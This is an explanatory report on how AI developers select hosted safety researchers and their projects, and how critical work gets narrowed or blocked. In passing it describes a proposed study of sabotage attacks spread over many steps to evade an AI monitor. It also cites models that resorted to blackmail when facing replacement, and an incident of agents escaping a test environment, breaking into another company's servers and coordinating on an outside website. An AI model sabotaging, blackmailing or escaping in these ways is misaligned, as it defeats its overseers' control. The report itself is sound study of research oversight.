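# Who Chooses the Outside Researchers Hosted by AI Developers, and What They Study

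## What hosting an outside researcher involves, and which decisions the developer makes

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies also host outside researchers, who work with the company's staff or resources for a few months without holding a regular job there. Hosted researchers work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They include engineers changing careers and professors on leave.

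Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) treats hosting outside researchers as a trend among the major developers. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellows programme since early 2025. *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (Shah, 2025) reports that about ten members of one Google DeepMind safety team supervised some 50 external researchers in a year, partly through a separate mentoring programme called MATS, and that those researchers produced about 25 papers. Many of these projects bear on the developers' own products, and the developer usually decides who comes and what they work on, so it has a say in which questions outsiders ask about it.

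### Four kinds of hosting, and one that is not

Companies use the titles loosely, so a researcher's title is less informative than who pays them, who employs them, who supervises the work and what they may use. The table shows the usual arrangements, though individual programmes differ.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who employs | Who supervises | What access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | Host, through a stipend | Not the host | Mentors on the host's staff | Computing budget, often public models only |
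| Residency | Host, through a salary | Host, for a fixed term | The host team the resident joins | What the team's work requires |
| Secondment | Home employer, host or a third party | Home employer | Host | What host and home employer agree |
| Visiting post | University, host or both | Usually the university | Visitor and host team together | Host's computing and staff |
| Access programme | Researcher's own institution; the company adds credits | Researcher's own institution | Nobody at the company | Public models |

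A fellow has a mentor and an income but no employment contract with the host. Anthropic told applicants to its first cohort that they would work full-time with its researchers but would not officially be its employees. Fellows do not necessarily get access to the host's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) offers its safety fellows a stipend, mentors and credits for its API (the interface through which any paying customer's software can query a model), but no internal access.

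Residents are paid employees of the developer. Lazarus (2025) reports in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* that OpenAI's residents work for six months as full employees, at a rate of $210,000 a year. They join OpenAI teams on projects already under way. Residents fit the definition of a hosted researcher only loosely, because they are legally employees and only the end date distinguishes them from other staff. OpenAI's program is not specific to safety, and it recruits people from fields such as physics and neuroscience who do not yet work on AI.

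A secondment is a loan of staff. The University of Exeter, which runs many, describes a secondee as working for the host, under its instruction and for its purposes, while the home employer keeps the contract. According to the Local Government Association's *A guide to the law on secondments* (2020), which covers British councils, a host that wants to dismiss a secondee can only end the secondment. The secondee then loses access to the host but returns to their old job and keeps their salary. The payer, employer and host can be three separate organisations. Under the Royal Society's *Industry Fellowships*, which move scientists between British universities and companies, the Society pays the basic salary, the home institution remains the employer, and a Society panel picks the fellows after independent peer review.

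Visiting posts are for academics who keep their university position. Google's *Visiting researcher program* takes professors and postdocs for three to twelve months, part-time or full-time, but currently accepts no external applications. A visit can also become much like a job. Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University, began an extended research leave in 2022 and has spent most of it leading a research group at Anthropic.

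In an access programme, unlike all of these arrangements, the researcher stays outside the company. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* offers up to $1,000 in credits for publicly available models. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a similar scheme, which normally gives $1,000 and excludes nonpublic models. The company still chooses who gets the credits. Anthropic limits them to topics it considers high priority and reserves the right to reject an application for any reason, without explanation. A rejected applicant loses only a modest subsidy, and can buy the same access and run the same study within the company's usage policy. A researcher who needs a host's internal systems may have no other way to do the work if the host refuses.

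### Why researchers want a host

The most obvious reason for an outside researcher to work inside a developer is access to what the company has not released. Some safety questions concern models still in testing or the company's internal safeguards, and others require a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Shah lists access to the weights of the best models among the advantages of working at a developer, along with large amounts of computing power and confidential knowledge of where research is heading. Outsiders can sometimes study an openly available model instead, but their results may not carry over to the system people actually use.

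Researchers gain a good deal from being hosted even if they never use an unreleased model. Anthropic funds its fellows with about $15,000 of computing power ("compute") a month, while its access programme provides a one-off $1,000. Staff also know which experiments have already failed, and those failures often go unpublished. Safety researchers often attack models to find out what makes them misbehave, which can break the rules for ordinary users. Anthropic does not exempt members of its access programme from those rules, but a close collaborator of an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption.

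Hosting can also lead to a job with the developer. More than 35% of past fellows went on to full-time safety jobs at Anthropic. At OpenAI, nearly every resident who performs well gets an offer, and by mid-2025 everyone with an offer had accepted, according to Lazarus. For someone entering the field, a fellowship is partly a long job interview, so the host has some influence even over matters it doesn't formally decide.

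### Five decisions and one proposal

A host can make five decisions about an outside researcher, usually in this order:

1. which topics to announce;
2. which people to admit;
3. which project to approve;
4. which resources to grant;
5. whether to renew the arrangement or offer a job.

Developers increasingly let AI agents write and run code on company machines, and a developer may use a second AI model to monitor the agents and flag suspicious actions. Suppose a postdoc in computer security suspects that such a monitor misses sabotage when an agent spreads it over many innocent-looking steps. The postdoc proposes to build 200 attacks of this kind, run them against one developer's real monitor, and publish the share that gets through.

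The developer first chooses which topics to announce. OpenAI lists "agentic oversight" among the priority areas of its fellowship, so the proposal would fit there. If the call had mentioned only privacy and robustness, for example, the postdoc might have looked elsewhere without ever applying, and a later count of rejected applications would not include the proposal.

If the postdoc applies, the host next assesses the person, commonly using references, coding tests and interviews. Most rejections at this stage probably have nothing to do with the proposal, and in many fellowships the applicant has no settled project yet. Still, the choice of people affects which questions get studied, because researchers bring their methods with them. A host that prefers machine-learning engineers to security specialists will get fewer studies that attack monitors, whatever its reasons (philosophers of science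 call one version of this effect industrial selection). Where a host takes no outside applications, the postdoc needs a personal contact to be considered.

Approval of the project comes third, and the proposal is most likely to change at this stage. At Anthropic, mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose among them and develop them with the mentor. A fellow with a different idea has to find a mentor who wants it. The mentor might suggest testing a monitor built from an openly available model, which would be quicker and raise no confidentiality problems. That could be good advice and could lead to a good paper, but readers would learn little from it about the monitor the company relies on.

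A single manager's preferences can matter a lot at this point, even without any instruction from above. Shah writes that staff on Google DeepMind's safety team mostly choose their own work, provided they can find collaborators and persuade him that the project could plausibly make AI safer. He estimates that his views drive about half of the team's priorities, though he calls the figure "completely made up". He favours work that the company will want to use or that needs a developer's special resources, and tends to steer other important work towards outside collaborations. This is a sensible way to divide labour, but it means that a proposal can fail for lack of fit even when nobody objects to what it might find.

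Even if a mentor backs the original plan, the host still has to grant the resources, and this fourth decision can undo the third. The postdoc needs the monitor, a safe copy of the environment in which the agents run, and an engineer's time to set it up. If the host supplies only public API credits, the approved project cannot run as designed. A security team may have good reason to refuse, since a working list of attacks on a live monitor is dangerous if it leaks. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a refusal reflects that risk or a wish to avoid bad news.

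The host makes its last decision when the funding runs out. Perhaps the first 50 attacks show a high miss rate, and the obvious next step, finding out why, would take another six months. The host can extend the arrangement, let it lapse, or offer the postdoc a job on a different team. A job offer may be best for the researcher and still end the project. The hope of an offer can also lead the postdoc to pick a safer topic at the start.

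Outsiders see the announced topics and the published papers, but rarely the three decisions in between. Unless a host keeps and releases records of what it turned down, they cannot tell whether the monitor study was weak, unsafe to run or merely unwelcome.

### What makes a project critical

The postdoc's study is a critical or adversarial project, meaning research whose likely findings could harm the host's reputation, delay a release, create legal liability or support regulation. A high miss rate could embarrass the company and might delay the next model's release until engineers fix the monitor.

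The definition depends on consequences for the host, not the researcher's attitude. The postdoc may admire the company and hope to work there. A fierce opponent of the AI industry may spend a fellowship making an interpretability tool run faster, which threatens nobody. If attitude were the test, a host could look open by admitting several outspoken critics and giving them all harmless topics. The same study can count as critical for one host and be welcome to another, for instance when it exposes a flaw only in a competitor's model. The word "likely" leaves room for argument, because someone has to guess at the findings before the work starts.

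Hosts do sometimes accept critical projects. Anthropic advertises a study in which its fellows put 16 models into simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. In 2026 a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents, an arrangement close to both a secondment and the postdoc's plan. These examples leave open whether hosts accept critical projects less often than other projects of equal quality.

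Even a small gap at each step can add up to one that matters, without anyone involved noticing a pattern. In an invented example, an ordinary proposal has an 80% chance of passing each of the four decisions before the research starts, and an equally good critical one has a 70% chance. If the steps are independent, about 41 of 100 ordinary proposals go ahead (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), compared with 24 of 100 critical ones (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

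### Agenda bias and outcome bias

If critical projects do drop out more often, the result is agenda bias, a skew in the set of questions studied, even if every answer is correct. Outcome bias is a skew in studies' findings on a question. The two can occur together, but they require different checks.

Medicine offers a simple example of outcome bias. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded clinical trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. A drug can look good in such a trial even if a competitor's product works better. A careful reader can catch this because the paper has to state what the drug was compared with. Likewise, if the postdoc's host allowed the monitor study but supplied only crude, easy attacks, a reviewer could look at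 the attacks and object.

Checking a study's methods will not catch every case of bias. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* points out that industry funding is associated with results that favour the sponsor, even among studies of similar methodological quality. The bias may come from how researchers frame the question or what they leave out of the report, but readers at least have a paper to examine.

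Agenda bias can exist even when every paper is sound. The same review of health research describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of projects that the food industry sponsored. About 40% of the projects looked at lack of physical activity as a health risk, and 10% at highly processed food. Exercise does affect health, and every one of the exercise studies could be flawless, but a reviewer who checked them all would not learn which studies of processed food went unfunded.

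Detecting agenda bias requires comparing a whole set of projects with what researchers would otherwise have studied. The food figures alone cannot show whether there is bias, because a 40-to-10 split is skewed only relative to some other split, such as the one among projects without industry money. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that earlier studies disagree about whether industry has skewed universities' research agendas. The ones that rely on surveys and interviews are not a reliable guide, because researchers may not notice what has influenced their choice of topic.

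## How developers choose fellows and assign their projects

A hosting programme's written rules are therefore a better source on the developer's influence than the researchers' own accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish enough about their safety fellowships for an outsider to trace most of the process an applicant goes through.

### From application to project at Anthropic

Anthropic began its programme as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who were matched with mentors in March 2025 and then worked for six months. It now runs several cohorts a year, and fellows stay for four months, sometimes longer. Applications to start in January 2027 were due by 18 October.

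Applicants first submit a written application and undergo a reference check. They then take technical tests and interviews, and finally have a research discussion. Constellation, which runs the shared workspace in Berkeley where many of the fellows sit, manages the applications and interviews as Anthropic's recruiting partner. During the pilot, Anthropic told applicants that it would evaluate them and make the offers itself. When recruiting for the May and July 2026 cohorts, it did not specify who makes the final decision or how much a prospective mentor's opinion counts.

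Anthropic has few formal requirements for applicants. They must be fluent in the programming language Python, available full-time, and already allowed to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. They don't need a PhD, publications or earlier experience in machine learning, because Anthropic cares much more about whether people can carry out research than about their credentials. Physicists and security engineers who would struggle to get a conventional research post can therefore apply, but the requirements exclude professors who can spare only two days a week, and probably lawyers who study liability for AI accidents.

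Anthropic also looks for fellows who might stay at the company. Its January 2026 listing described a good applicant as someone who is excited to move into full-time safety research and "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". Anthropic used the same wording for a parallel group of security fellows. This interest is not a strict requirement, since the company encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every qualification. It also did not promise fellows a job.

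It probably still changes who applies. Some people may read it and conclude that the programme isn't for them, such as a professor who plans to return to her university, a government evaluator on a career break, or a researcher who thinks nobody should be building these systems yet. These people have less to lose than other fellows if a finding embarrasses the host. Other applicants will exaggerate their interest in a job, which makes the filter less effective but also means they start the fellowship presenting themselves as future colleagues.

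Admission does not settle what a fellow will study. That happens during mentor matching, when fellows choose among the ideas that mentors pitch. For the 2026 cohorts Anthropic named 15 potential mentors, Sam Bowman among them, and indicated that there were others. The projects have to align with Anthropic's research priorities, and the mentors lead them in a handful of areas:

- scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise models that are more capable than their supervisors;
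- adversarial robustness and AI control, or keeping systems safe when someone attacks them or when the model itself works against its users;
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study how misbehaviour arises;
- mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings;
- AI security;
- model welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral weight.

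The areas have changed since the pilot, when Anthropic gave three examples. One was dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm. The areas for 2026 do not include that heading, but fellows have continued to do this kind of work. One pair built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The areas are therefore not strict boundaries, but people deciding whether to apply have little other information.

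Fellows mainly use openly available models and public APIs, so they can run experiments on the models Anthropic sells, which is enough for much safety research. The postdoc's monitor study would need an exception. The published terms don't rule one out, but four months is a short time to request one, wait for an answer and finish a paper.

### What the success figures count

Over 65% of Anthropic's more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows later joined its staff. In January 2026, the company reported that over 80% of fellows in its previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer.

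The figures may not be comparable, so the apparent decline may not be real. Anthropic does not define the group behind each percentage, and recent fellows have had less time to publish. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80 of the first 100 fellows published and 50 of the next 100 have published so far. The combined rate would be 65% (130 of 200), even if the second group eventually matched the first. "Produced papers" may also be a looser test than "published work", since it could include finished drafts. One hiring figure counts job offers and the other counts accepted jobs, so people who turned Anthropic down could account for the whole gap.

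The publication rate has a more basic weakness as evidence of whether host selection skews research. If a mentor talks a fellow out of a critical project and into a harmless one that leads to a paper, the rate goes up. It would be more useful to know why the remaining fellows, who could number about 70 if the rate is close to 65%, have not published. Some will still be working, and others will have had experiments that failed. A few may have found something that the host preferred not to release, though there may be no such cases. The number of applicants would also be useful.

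### OpenAI's safety fellowship

OpenAI announced its pilot fellowship on 6 April 2026. Applications closed on 3 May, and the company promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. The fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, about a month longer than Anthropic's.

OpenAI's topic list is broader. Besides agentic oversight, it includes safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy-preserving safety methods, scalable ways of reducing risk, and the kinds of misuse that could do the most damage. The company added "among others", so applicants could propose other topics. It welcomed social scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction, as well as computer scientists and security researchers. It was especially interested in empirical, technically strong work that would matter to the wider research community. That last criterion is independent of the company's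 own needs, whereas Anthropic ties its fellows' projects to its own priorities.

OpenAI requires references and prioritises research ability, technical judgement and execution over specific credentials. Its announcement does not list wanting a job at OpenAI as a criterion, although one stated purpose of the programme is to develop the next generation of talent. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a substantial output by the end of the programme, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). Fellows work closely with OpenAI mentors, but the announcement does not specify who proposes the project. Fellows might pursue their own plans or choose from a mentor's list, as at Anthropic. For an applicant with a critical project in mind, this is probably the most important thing to find out before accepting.

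OpenAI wrote that "we" would review all submissions, which suggests that the company makes the final choice, but it did not name the reviewers. Constellation is also involved, providing desks in Berkeley for fellows who want them and an address for applicants' questions. Its involvement does not make either programme independent, since a recruiting partner normally applies its client's criteria, and neither company has said that Constellation can admit someone the company doesn't want. It is unclear how much screening Constellation does for OpenAI, but if the same organisation screens applicants for several developers, someone rejected by one programme may also find it harder to get into another.

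On 27 August, a month after the deadline for notifying applicants, OpenAI's announcement still named no fellows. The fellowship does not end until February, so it is too early to tell from its papers which research questions made it through the selection of fellows and projects.

Fellows have no access to internal systems, but OpenAI gives some outside organisations access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. They work on site in a secure environment, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI is thus willing to have outsiders investigate the postdoc's question about monitors, but through established organisations. An individual with the same question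 could get a mentor and a stipend through the fellowship, but not access to the monitoring systems.

### Google DeepMind, and how the programmes compare

At Google DeepMind, a lot depends on individual supervisors, who each took on about five external researchers in a year, according to Shah's figures. Some of those researchers came through MATS, an outside body that had some part in bringing them in. Google's programme for visiting professors does not accept outside applications, so nobody can count how many people would have applied.

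The table compares the two fellowships with two programmes that provide only access. The last row comes from OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), which describes a programme offering free use of the company's models to 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers.

| Programme | Who selects | Who proposes the project | What access | What the company publishes about rejections |
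|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fellows | Apparently Anthropic; Constellation manages applications and interviews | Mentors pitch, fellows choose and adapt | Mostly open models and public APIs, with about $15,000 of compute a month | No figures in the announcement or listing |
| OpenAI safety fellows | Apparently OpenAI | Not stated | API credits, no internal systems | No figures in the announcement |
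| Anthropic external access | Anthropic | Researcher, within Anthropic's priority topics | Credits for public models, normally $1,000 | May reject without explanation |
| ChatGPT for academic researchers | A lottery among eligible applicants, for the first 10,000 places | Researcher | OpenAI's models and tools, free | More than 13,000 applications, for up to 65,000 places |

OpenAI turned to a lottery in August 2026, after applications far exceeded the places in the first wave. The company still decides who is eligible, but it selects at random from that group, so eligible sceptics and admirers of the company have the same odds of getting access. The public can also see roughly how many people will miss out. A lottery suits this case because the software accounts being allocated are much alike. Randomly matching fellows to mentors would be harder to defend, since a mentor in interpretability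 may have little to teach someone who wants to study fraud.

### How the choice of question narrows

The topic list influences who applies, so it affects the choice of fellows before the host reviews any applications. Neither Anthropic's areas nor OpenAI's include research on the developers themselves, such as whether a company keeps its published safety promises. That work doesn't obviously belong in a technical fellowship, so leaving it out isn't a sign of bad faith. But a researcher looking for a paid start in AI safety will find no heading that obviously suits a study of how companies misbehave, while several suit a study of how models misbehave.

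At the matching stage, a fellow's chance of finding a mentor depends on the number of mentors as well as their interests. Suppose an unusual question would appeal to one staff researcher in twenty, and a fellow can put it to all 15 mentors Anthropic named for its safety fellows. If the mentors' interests are independent, the chance that at least one would take the project is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. With the five potential mentors Anthropic named for its security fellows, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Anthropic asks people to apply to just one of the two programmes, so the postdoc, whose study belongs equally to AI control and to security, would have to guess which group is more likely to include a willing mentor.

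The true chances are probably lower. People who work for the same company and share its priorities tend to find the same things uninteresting, so 15 mentors offer fewer than 15 independent chances. A willing mentor may also have no room for another fellow.

Fellows with limited access can usually still study a modified version of their question. Studying a substitute built from an open model, like the one a mentor might suggest to the postdoc, would probably help other researchers more than studying one company's private system, because anyone could repeat the work. But it wouldn't show whether this company's safeguard works today, which regulators and customers would want to know.

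The hope of a job works differently, because it depends on what the fellow believes rather than what the host wants. A fellow might think she has a 40% chance of an offer if she takes one of her mentor's favourite projects, and a 30% chance if she spends four months showing that a company safeguard fails. She may be quite wrong, and her mentor might be delighted by the second project. But unless someone convinces her of this, she has a reason to choose the first, and her mentor will never learn that there was an alternative.

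The short duration has the same effect. Anthropic wants a public output from each fellow, and during the pilot it aimed for every fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper. A project that needs a security review, or that may well find nothing, is a poor choice for someone who has four months and wants to be hired afterward.

These pressures overlap. A topic that is missing from the list will often lack a mentor too, and a fellow who worries about her prospects will avoid projects that require special access anyway. Multiplying separate pass rates, as in the earlier example with 70% and 80%, therefore exaggerates how many proposals fail. The overlap also makes the causes hard to tell apart. If no fellow studies a company's internal monitoring, the reason could be the topic list, the access rules, the mentors or the fellows' own caution, and changing only one of these might make no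 difference.

### The case for letting the host choose

Developers have good reasons for choosing people and projects themselves. The programmes are largely for newcomers. Someone who has just left a physics department rarely knows which safety questions are both open and answerable in four months, so it helps to be pitched a project by a mentor who has worked on the subject for years. Anthropic started its programme after working with outside collaborators on about a dozen projects in one year and concluding that people with little experience could speed up progress on its safety priorities if they had enough support.

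Mentors also know which results the company could use. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) from only a handful of examples. The method became a key component of Anthropic's safeguards under ASL-3, one of the levels in its system for matching precautions to a model's risks. An outside panel might have judged the idea sound but could hardly have known whether the company would adopt it. Other projects have been useful well beyond the host company, such as an open-source tool that partly traces the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

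A mentor who thinks a project is pointless will probably give it less time, and a beginner with an absent mentor may finish with nothing. Forcing staff to supervise projects they don't want would therefore not help the fellows.

Fellowships are also expensive. For 2026, Anthropic advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week for fellows in the United States, or roughly $65,000 over four months, and a compute budget that comes to $60,000. The total is about $125,000 per fellow before counting the mentor's time, and few people on staff can supervise this work. A company that pays this much can reasonably expect some say in the research it funds, as most employers and many charities would.

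These arguments are strong for a career-changer without a research plan, but much weaker for an experienced academic who arrives with a detailed proposal and needs access more than guidance. Mentors' knowledge of the systems is a good reason to let them decline projects they could not supervise. It does not justify making the company the only source of topics, and it has no bearing on whether the company should publish how many proposals it turned down. Cost is a better argument for controlling a programme's size than its content, since a critical study of an open model costs about as much as a favourable one.

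### The dispute over mathematics in October 2026

In autumn 2026 OpenAI had to choose outsiders for a different purpose, and a group of leading mathematicians objected to the company choosing them. OpenAI announced in a 21 September statement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics. Only people at OpenAI could use the model. The company needed mathematicians to advise on how to release the results, and later to help make sense of them.

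OpenAI first tried to set up an advisory board. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company approached some of the eventual members, and they and the company agreed that they would instead form an independent group and invite the other members. AGMAI has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Another member, Martin Hairer (2026), writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members are unpaid and that the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, provides their technical and legal support. Apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public. AGMAI can only advise, and OpenAI still makes every decision about a release.

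AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies, and then published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. In the paper, it asked developers to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use. It also said that developers that released results nobody yet understood should pay for the work of understanding them, but that mathematicians should direct that work. It recommended that existing nonprofit institutions with established procedures for distributing funds, rather than AGMAI itself, decide how to hand out the money.

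Another of its requests is that developers releasing many results at once explain how they chose the problems, and how many others of comparable difficulty their models tried and failed to solve. Readers can't judge what the successes mean without knowing about the failures. The request would be just as useful for fellowships, because a list of fellows' papers is also hard to interpret without the proposals that didn't lead to papers.

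On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts. The next day the Association for Human Mathematics, a campaigning group, accused it of ignoring AGMAI's central request while claiming legitimacy from AGMAI's involvement. AHM (2026) urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The accusation is one-sided, since AGMAI had also given detailed advice for developers that went ahead despite its request. But it does identify a risk for any outside body that can only advise, because the company can mention the body's existence and still decline its advice.

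AGMAI returned to the subject on 25 October with a paper on the disadvantages of designating mathematicians for the release of AI results. *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (Seskir, 2026) summarises two of its objections. If a company appoints the researchers who interpret its results, the rest of the community has less freedom to decide what to work on. The appointments may also encourage researchers to align with the company's priorities. The second objection closely resembles the worry about fellows who hope for a job, although the appointees here include established professors.

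OpenAI released three more results the following day, in mathematics, computer science and physics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called the manuscripts a form of "raw research data". Under a new approach, it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand each result. These experts had advised three different release strategies. By Seskir's account, OpenAI left the groups free to reach their own conclusions. It also acknowledged that its choice of the first conveners shaped who took part first and who had early access.

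That concession matters because the groups were already free to reach their own conclusions. Letting a group write whatever it likes about a proof protects well against outcome bias, but not against agenda bias, because OpenAI had already picked the results and the people who would convene the groups. Fellowships have the same gap, since a host can keep a promise never to interfere with a fellow's findings after its own staff have selected the fellow and pitched the project.

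The mathematicians were in a stronger position than most hosted safety researchers, though. They were explaining the company's successes, so OpenAI had little to fear from most of what they might say. Early access to a manuscript also stops being an advantage once the manuscript is public and anyone can check the proof. A safety researcher who is refused access to an internal monitor usually can't expect it to become public later.

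OpenAI's funding for mathematicians came closer to what AGMAI had recommended. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with the rise of AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as the other two partners. Seskir describes OpenAI's contribution to the foundation as support for independently administered work on AI-generated results. A mathematician who wants to show that one of the celebrated proofs is less important than it looks can therefore seek support without first persuading anyone at OpenAI. But the foundation is funding the study of results that are already public. It can't give anyone access to the model that produced them, and researchers need that kind of access from a host to study many safety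 questions.

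## How critical or adversarial projects are refused, limited or never proposed

A developer can stop a critical project by rejecting it, never answering, approving it without its sensitive part, or withdrawing access once the work is under way. A researcher can also drop the idea before proposing it, in the hope of staying welcome. A suspended account comes with a dated notice that a journalist can check, while an idea that nobody proposes leaves no trace, so the documented cases are a poor guide to which of these is most common.

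### Rejection and silence

An applicant who is openly rejected could publish the letter or email beside the original proposal, but few have a reason to. Someone who wants to apply again, to the same host or another, gains little by complaining in public, and publishing the letter also reveals that a company found the idea wanting. No well-known AI case includes everything an outsider would need, namely a critical proposal, the host's written refusal and the reason for it. There also appears to be no survey of researchers whom developers have turned down, and the available testimony mostly describes silence rather than open rejection.

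Much of the evidence comes from *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Its 23 authors work on AI safety, security and law, and many do red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. The paper describes researchers who applied to companies' access programmes and heard nothing, or were rejected without a reason. People who already knew someone at a company seemed to do better, and the paper notes a "strong impression" that this was true at OpenAI. It also suggests that some applicants may have heard nothing simply because companies had assigned few staff to a large backlog of applications.

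An applicant who hears nothing can prove that she applied, but not why the company didn't answer. A backlog or a weak proposal would explain the silence as well as a wish to avoid the study. Silence can also do more damage than a refusal, because the applicant may wait for months before taking the project elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues described researchers as having to choose between waiting for an unresponsive programme and going ahead in breach of the company's rules. OpenAI's safety fellowship partly avoids this problem because it had a notification date, so applicants who had heard nothing by then could infer a refusal, though not the reason for it.

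The 2024 testimony is good evidence that these things happened but weak evidence of how often. The authors drew on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledged that the sample was skewed towards people who had gone ahead with safety research. It left out those who had no access or had given up for fear of legal trouble, so it probably understates deterrence. It may also overstate how often researchers had problems, because the authors were campaigning for a change in company policy and researchers with a bad experience had more to contribute to the discussions.

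### Approval without the sensitive part

A host can accept a project but remove whatever made it critical. It might supply records from a shorter period, substitute an older model, or ask the researcher to leave a result out of the paper. Comparing the first proposal with the final protocol would provide the best evidence of such changes, but researchers seldom publish the first proposal. Readers cannot tell who wanted the limits stated in the finished study.

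The best-documented example is an outside investigation rather than a fellowship. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the visit. The three worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total and focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those noted in the report.

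US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) suspected that OpenAI had nevertheless limited the audit. In a letter of 9 September to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he cited *New York Times* reporting that the company had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. They suggested that the company knew about the site by June. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested, and if so why. His letter relies on press reports and online sources, and does not establish whether OpenAI denied any such requests.

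METR's statement about redactions is compatible with the senator's complaint. A company can limit what researchers examine and then leave their report untouched, and a reader who looks only for redactions will not notice the limit. There may have been good reasons for the narrow scope here, since the week in question could have been the most informative one and a wider search would have delayed a report that many people wanted quickly. Checking this would require METR's original request, OpenAI's reply, and at least a sample of the records from other weeks.

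Companies can also limit a project when the researcher wants to publish. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they were concerned about trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company keeps some safety information private because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive.

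Both reasons are plausible, and sometimes an outsider can confirm that a company has applied them fairly. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. Readers with only the public version could not have reached that conclusion.

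An individual fellow rarely has anyone to carry out such a check, and has less bargaining power than an established evaluator. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) cite reports that developers have limited even evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded results on very short deadlines. If a well-known organisation accepts such terms, a postdoc on a four-month stipend is unlikely to get better ones.

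### Loss of access

Withdrawal of access is the best-documented way that projects are limited, because it leaves the researcher with dated notices, failed logins and bills. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot judge whether each suspension was a mistake, a routine application of the rules or a reprisal.

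The case they did describe involved Midjourney, which makes an image generator. An artist's tests had found what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning, justification or refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. The company also barred credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

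A suspension like this could happen without anyone at the company disliking the finding, because a researcher testing for plagiarism writes prompts much like those of a user who wants to plagiarise, and an automated filter may treat them the same way. But Longpre and colleagues also reported that Midjourney had changed its terms to threaten account suspension or legal action over this kind of research, so a filter's mistake may not fully explain the suspension.

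Account suspensions can discourage even researchers who have never been suspended. Researchers often need the same account for several projects, so a study that might lead to suspension puts the others at risk too. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes a similar fear among social media researchers, who may hesitate to publish if they could lose access to a platform's data.

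The 2024 paper asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its protection for security research to academic research on model safety, though the paper still found the scope ambiguous. Anthropic and Meta then reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. The paper compared seven developers and found an appeals process at three. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions.

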